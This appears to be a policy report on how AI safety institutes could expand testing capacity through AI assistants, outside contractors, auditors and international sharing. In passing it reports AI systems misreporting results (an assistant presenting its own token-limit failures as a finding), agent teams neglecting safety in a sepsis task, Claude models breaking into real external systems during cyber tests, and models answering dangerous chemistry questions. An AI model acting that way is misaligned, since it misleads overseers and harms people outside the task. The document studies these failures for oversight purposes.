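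In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A safety institute would want a human tester to catch this mistake, but a tester in a hurry might miss it because the write-up would look like an ordinary result.

### Why faster staff need not make a faster institute

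Suppose that staff work takes up 40% of the time between the start of an evaluation and its report, and that AI makes this work three times faster. The timed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade found a gain of about that size for summarising reports, though not for other tasks. If nothing else changes, the speed-up for the whole report is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the time that staff work takes up and s is the number of times faster it becomes. With p = 0.4 and s = 3, the report is ready only 1.36 times faster. A report that used to take 50 days now takes about 37. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and they use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

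| Staff work as a share of the total time | Work 3 times faster | Work 10 times faster | Work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

If staff work takes up 40% of the 50 days, even doing it instantly would save only 20 days. Approvals, vetting and negotiations with the developer take up the other 30. If people spend a quarter of the original staff time checking the AI's output, the overall speed-up falls from 1.36 to 1.2.

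Neither institute publishes how long each stage of a report takes, so the 40% is an assumption. The share may be much higher in an emergency, and AI would then help more. The UK institute's quick results on Mythos suggest that approvals need not take long when leaders care about the result.

The formula also does not measure how many reports an institute can produce. Staff can work on a second report while the first waits for approval. If each report needs a third as much labour, the same team could finish up to three times as many in a year, although each would still take 37 days. AI should therefore help more with clearing a backlog than with speeding up a single urgent report.

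That works until the reports reach someone who has no more time than before. Suppose a director spends 30% of the week signing off reports, at half a day each. By the earlier queue formula, a report waits less than two hours of working time on average. If the number of reports triples, signing them off takes 90% of the week and the average wait rises to four and a half days. The UK institute's directors have many other duties, so they would run out of time sooner than the director in this example.

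### Delays that AI could shorten, and decisions that someone must answer for

Much of the waiting is for paperwork that leads to a decision. AI could speed up the paperwork, but somebody still has to make the decision and explain it if it goes wrong.

| Cause of delay | What AI could speed up | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a new model | Drafting agreements and comparing their terms | What to accept, and whether to go public if the developer refuses |
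| Security vetting | Collecting and cross-checking records | Whether to trust the person |
| Approval of a risky test | Listing what has changed since the last approval | How much risk the test may carry |
| Release of a report | Searching for details that would help an attacker | What to publish and what to keep secret |

The task in the third row may be the most valuable. An outdated decision on internet access contributed to the UK institute's July incident. An assistant could keep a list of such decisions and alert staff whenever a much more capable model arrives. This takes persistence rather than scientific judgement, and busy people tend to neglect it.

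AI assistants have less scope to speed up security vetting. For defence contractors' staff, the decision on a clearance takes longer than the investigation, so most of the wait would remain even if an assistant finished the record checks in an hour. A government could let software decide the simplest cases, but the government would have to explain any mistake, either to the person the software wrongly rejected or to Parliament if the software cleared a spy.

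Testers who negotiate access to a model depend on others to grant it. METR (2026), the non-profit that the UK institute asked to review its incident, had 10 business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5. AI tools could help testers do more in that time, but only Anthropic could extend it. An assistant also could not have shortened this autumn's White House hold on new models for British testers.

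Developers may also control part of what a tester can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. Negotiating such cuts takes time, even if the testers write quickly.

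### Errors that nobody notices

An AI assistant can save almost all the time a task takes and still leave an institute worse off if it misses the one result that matters. In the UK institute's incident, 10 of 122 runs were bad. If an assistant read all the transcripts, recognised 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, staff would need to read about 15 transcripts instead of 122, but one bad run would not be among them.

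But if the assistant's errors were independent, it would have a 65% chance of missing at least one of the 10 runs. That is too high after a real incident, so people still have to read every transcript. It might be acceptable for routine tests, particularly if nobody would otherwise read most of the transcripts.

Staff may also stop checking for mistakes. In the Department for Business and Trade trial, 22% of diary-keepers said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they had not. Some of the second group may have missed the mistakes, though others may have been lucky or used the tool only for simple tasks. Many managers in the Australian trial couldn't tell which work came from Copilot, which makes it harder to decide which documents need a closer check.

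The institutes could measure this by planting known faults in a sample of transcripts and counting how many the assistant and its human reviewers find. They would have to repeat the test with every new version of the assistant, since one that makes fewer mistakes overall may still make new kinds of mistakes.

### Teams of agents that share responsibility badly

An institute could try to replace missing staff with a team of AI agents, one of which divides up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such a team can choose less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

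In one of their experiments, the agents had to write a program that chooses which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, in which each coder wrote one part of the program.

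With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. In a second experiment, the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on the next.

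Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in a team tended to keep to their own part of the program. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap in the sepsis experiment, but explained the recommender results much less clearly.

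Human organisations have the same weakness, and two of their usual remedies, reviewing each other's work and talking in a group chat, did not reliably close the gap for the agents either. The best results came when the manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe and one coder became responsible for its overall safety, with the power to change any file.

If an institute had one agent build the simulated network, another write the instructions and a third set the internet controls, each could do its job correctly and the test could still reach real targets. Giving one agent the power to change everything seems like an easy fix, but that agent would be harder to contain than one that keeps to its task. In this year's incidents, agents went beyond what their operators intended. For dangerous tests, a person should probably hold that power, and an agent should only be able to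 report problems.

The study tested only Anthropic models, and the researchers chose tasks with conflicting goals. The gap might be much smaller on an ordinary coding job with no trade-off between safety and cost.

### Relying on the companies being tested

The best assistants come from the companies whose models the institutes test. A developer could raise its prices or withdraw its tool during a dispute. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, test questions and unpublished findings pass through them. A contract can forbid the developer from reading or training on this material, but the institute would struggle to check that the developer complied.

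The assistant may also share the faults of the model it is examining. Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read transcripts from five Claude models, including itself. They told it to report a behaviour only if it could quote a passage showing it. This rule is a sensible guard against invented findings, but it doesn't help when the assistant fails to recognise a behaviour as a problem. Adding a second model from a rival company would help if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

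An institute can reduce its dependence by using its own computers to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. The model would probably be somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones, and the institute would need more hardware. But test material would stay inside the building, and nobody outside the institute could switch the model off.

Every tool also needs security approval before it can handle sensitive material, and some users remain cautious even after approval. In the cross-government trial, worries about sensitive data reduced the benefits for a minority of users. One user told the Department for Business and Trade, "I was probably more hesitant to use it than I should have been". An institute's engineers have better reasons to hesitate, because they handle unreleased models and methods of attack. An assistant that lacks approval for classified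 work cannot help with the tests that the US centre runs alongside the National Security Agency.

### The optimists' reply

The government trials tested chatbots from two years ago, so newer models may help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised trial, compared people using two much newer models, giving everyone eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so this measures only the gain from a better model. The trial used a single task that a computer can score, which is the kind of work agents do best.

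AI assistants can also go from being partly useful on a task to fully automating it, sometimes quickly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better than those available a year earlier would have.

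Optimists also argue that an institute does not have to keep its old procedures. In the earlier example of a 50-day report, staff work takes 20 days and waiting takes 30. Tripling the speed of staff work would cut the total to about 37 days, and halving the waiting would cut it to 35. Doing both would cut it to about 22 days, making the process 2.3 times as fast. Faster staff work strengthens the case for reforming procedures because each day of waiting becomes a larger share of the total time.

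Institutes could cut some of that waiting without anyone giving up responsibility. Directors could approve a whole class of tests in advance, as Britain's class approvals do for hiring, within fixed limits on internet access and model capability. Software could stop any run that crossed those limits. A standing agreement with each developer would avoid a new negotiation over access for every model. A minister or director would have to accept some risk, but these changes need little new technology and no AI.

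AI could also ease the shortage of people to train newcomers. In the earlier example of doubling a body of 100 people in a year, training took about 12 person-years of colleagues' time. If an assistant answered half of the newcomers' questions, it would free about six of those. But newcomers with good tools will also produce more work for experienced staff to check, and beginners are the least likely to notice when an AI's result is wrong.

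Better models can speed up an institute's staff, but they can also be harder to test. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a new model lets staff work 1.8 times faster but takes 1.8 times as much work to test properly, the institute gains nothing. Whether it gains depends on how much of the extra work is engineering, which agents do well, and how much is judgement, where they still fell short this autumn. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

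## Whether outside bodies can carry part of the work

Governments can also give some of the work to outside organizations. Companies and non-profits already test models, and institutes in different countries share tools. A public laboratory devoted to AI and run by a contractor is still a proposal.

### A laboratory run by a contractor

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory that would be a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). A university, non-profit or company runs such a centre under a renewable agreement of up to five years. The operator must work in the public interest and have no conflicts of interest, but it can hire outside the civil service rules.

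The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and advise the Commerce Department on standards and export controls. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is only $186,000 per person, less than the top ordinary federal salary, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers would cost. IFP's method gives $454,000 per person. At that rate, $130 million would pay for about 286 people, and $30 million, a plausible budget for the small version, would pay for about 66. The laboratory would have fewer staff if it used its freedom to pay more.

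Setting up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is slow. The department must publish three notices over 90 days, get a review from the White House's procurement office, show that no existing body can do the work, and choose an operator. NIST's only FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity, took 17 months from its first notice in April 2013 to a signed contract. At that pace, a notice in January 2027 would lead to a contract in June 2028, and the operator would then have to hire people.

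The existing cyber security centre might be a faster way to start. MITRE, the non-profit that has run it since 2014, has a contract until 2029 (MITRE 2024). In December 2025 NIST also gave MITRE $20 million to set up two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. That is twice the US centre's annual budget, so NIST can find money for outside AI work when it considers it a priority. The Federation objects that the cyber security centre does not do general model evaluation. But much of the most urgent testing measures hacking ability, and if MITRE could do that part, Commerce would find it harder to show that it needs a new laboratory.

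The government would still have to judge the laboratory's work, and the Federation gives that job to the US centre. If one expert could oversee ten researchers, a laboratory of 66 would need six or seven overseers, about a quarter of the centre's staff. Some of them would also have to spend the 17 months writing requirements before the contract, with no help yet from the laboratory.

Congress could instead loosen the hiring and pay rules for the centre itself. Obernolte's bill, as set out in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary. Fifteen people would be a large addition to a staff of about 25, and hiring them would not require a new institution.

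### Companies that build tests

The US centre already has help from Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI models for governments and businesses. Their first joint product, DualChem, came out on 28 October. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

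Writing 600 specialist questions is slow, and a centre with one or two chemists would struggle to do it alone. The centre chose the subject, and Scale expects the government to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale's head of policy says the company could "easily" do the same in any other field. The claim is partly a sales pitch, since the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the two sides announced their partnership.

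An institute that buys a test from an outside body still has to check it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real external systems during cyber security tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic has far more AI experts than any government institute, yet one of the incidents, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August. A smaller buyer would be less likely to catch such a mistake.

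### Non-profits that review developers

METR does work that an institute might otherwise have to do. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). In September, its president briefed senators on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders, about as many people as the US centre employs in total.

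Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR has a small contract with the EU AI Office but takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be a significant cost. Donations can also create conflicts of interest. The UK institute, for example, helps fund METR and has asked it to review the institute's July incident. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict it cannot remove.

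Developers decide what METR can see, and their terms can change quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto or cut the review. It did neither, although the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as an employee, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

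Outside review seems to change what companies know and publish. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's own scan missed the last of its four incidents, which it found only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

This arrangement depends on the developer's goodwill, as the institutes' own access does. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum (2026) with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to accept evaluators they do not own, who do no other significant business with them and whose pay does not depend on the findings. It also asks for several evaluators in each company, all free to say where they disagree. A commercial tester that sells other services to developers would fail these conditions even if its tests were good.

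Outside testers also give thieves another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Government bodies make such mistakes too, but each extra organisation with access to an unreleased model adds another place where they can happen.

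### A clearinghouse for auditors

Developers usually choose their own outside testers, so a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from developers who opt in. The body would also assign an auditor to each audit, so auditors could publish unfavorable findings without losing future work.

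The weak point is that developers could opt out. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on AI testing, cites Euro NCAP as a voluntary scheme that has worked. The scheme has crash-tested cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part because a strong safety rating is worth having. AI developers may have less to gain. Car buyers want safe cars, but an AI model that is good at finding software flaws may be both more useful to customers and more dangerous.

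A draft bill from Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make audits compulsory. Large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the US centre, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Developers would apparently still pick their own auditors, the problem the clearinghouse is meant to solve. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. But a House Democratic commission on AI declined to support the draft, partly because groups it had consulted thought it was too weak to be a basis for talks.

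Neither proposal would replace the government's own testing. Under the draft bill, auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, not what a new model can do. The centre would also have to license and supervise the auditors. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help write the requirements and the national accreditation service certify the firms, which would spare the institute most of the routine checks.

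Auditing also needs an agreed standard. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as there are for checking a company's books. Until there are, a certificate from an accredited auditor could give false reassurance. Government testers face the same uncertainty, but they are careful to say that they do not certify anything.

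### Shared software and grants

Inspect is probably the UK institute's most widely used contribution to outside capacity. Teams that adopt it do not have to build their own system for running tests and recording results, and they can share the tests they write with other teams that use it. METR has released a complementary tool, Hawk, which runs very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. METR says at least one government unit uses Hawk, so non-profits also help governments.

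Free software saves labour mainly on the parts of testing that are the same everywhere. Each institute still has to decide what to test and interpret the results. The UK institute must also maintain Inspect and support its users. A fault in software that most testers share could distort results in several countries.

Grants buy research that an institute has no time to do, such as the 20 projects on society's resilience that the UK institute funded in 2025. Experts have to choose the projects and review the results. If that took eight days for each grant, 20 grants would use 160 days, or about three quarters of one person's working year. Twenty funded teams would normally produce far more than that, so grants are an efficient use of expert time when the subject can wait, but a poor way to test a model that comes out next week. The British government also has an £11 million fund for new assurance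 technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could complement it by helping firms become trusted suppliers.

### Dividing the work between countries

The international network of institutes began in 2024. The AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, said the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

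The narrower purpose suits an American administration that distrusts the word "safety", and may have helped keep the United States involved. NIST hosted the San Diego meeting and said the US centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. At the meeting, members agreed on some core principles for evaluation but did not settle how to test a whole AI system, including the software and tools around a model. The AI Security Institute lists this as an open question. The network has since published guidance on best practice.

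Common methods save work if one institute can rely on another's results. Joint tests are a step towards that. The British and American bodies have tested several models together, most recently Moonshot's Kimi K3, and members of the wider network have run joint exercises in several languages. Dividing the work by language is sensible, because staff in Kenya or South Korea can check answers that British staff cannot read. If ten institutes ran the same English test on the same model, they would learn little more than one would, except whether the result was repeatable.

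The most urgent results are the hardest to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by whether it belongs to a company and how much damage a leak could do.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, test software, definitions of incidents, lessons on running an institute | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, results after release | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, companies' security incidents |

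Pre-deployment evaluation, the institutes' central task, is mostly in the last column. A leak could help a rival company or a hostile state, and developers might stop cooperating with an institute that shared too widely. Thurnherr accepts that two trusted allies could still exchange some of this material privately. Obernolte's bill would let the US centre share information and exchange staff with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries. But the White House's September request kept new models even from Britain, America's closest partner in this work.

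For now, the network may take up more of the UK institute's staff time than it saves, because the institute coordinates it and has more experience to offer than most members. That could change if other institutes become good enough to take over whole areas of testing.

### How much expert time outsourcing saves

Suppose a job would take an institute's own experts T days. If the institute outsources it, they still need F days to specify the work, choose a contractor and agree on security. They then spend a fraction c of the original time checking the result. The expert time used is

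expert days = F + cT

Outsourcing saves time only when T is greater than F / (1 − c). The figures in the table are illustrative, with F set at 30 days. A negative number means that outsourcing takes more of the institute's expert time than doing the job in-house.

| Days to do the job in-house | Days saved if checking takes a quarter of the time | Days saved if checking takes half |
|---|---|---|
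| 20 | −15 | −20 |
| 40 | 0 | −10 |
| 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 400 | 270 | 170 |

Small jobs are not worth outsourcing one at a time. But ten 20-day tests under a single standing contract count as one 200-day job, and outsourcing them would save 120 days if checking the work takes a quarter as long as doing it. That is a good argument for a long-term partner such as an FFRDC. For an urgent test, an institute that wants to publish within six days, as the British one did on Mythos, cannot spend 30 days arranging a contract first.

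Outsourcing might also move the same experts around. METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, as elizabethbarnes wrote in a forum post on METR's behalf. If an outside laboratory hired its people from METR and the US centre, the total number of testers would not rise. Recruiting people who would never join the civil service, such as researchers who want to publish freely or foreigners who cannot get a federal job, would increase the total. Nobody seems to have measured how large that group is.

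Secret work is harder to move to outside bodies, but it is possible. In the United States, contractors run Los Alamos, whose scientists design nuclear weapons. Staff need clearances, which take months, so a new AI laboratory would be slow to start secret work. Some decisions have to stay with officials. A contractor can find out that a model helps people break into power stations, but a minister or president has to decide whether to warn the public, press the developer to delay the release, or tell an ally.

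NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is the best example of outsourcing that worked. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, and the laboratory built Perseverance and ran the mission. A panel of experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists thought such laboratories do best when the sponsor sets the objectives and leaves the methods to them, and when both sides have strong technical staff who trust each other. The Energy Department, however, increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also accused some federally funded research and development centers of mission creep.

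A Mars mission takes years to plan and its goal changes little, whereas an AI laboratory would have to change its tests every few months. NASA also had thousands of its own engineers and scientists to judge the work, while the Commerce Department would start with about 25 people.
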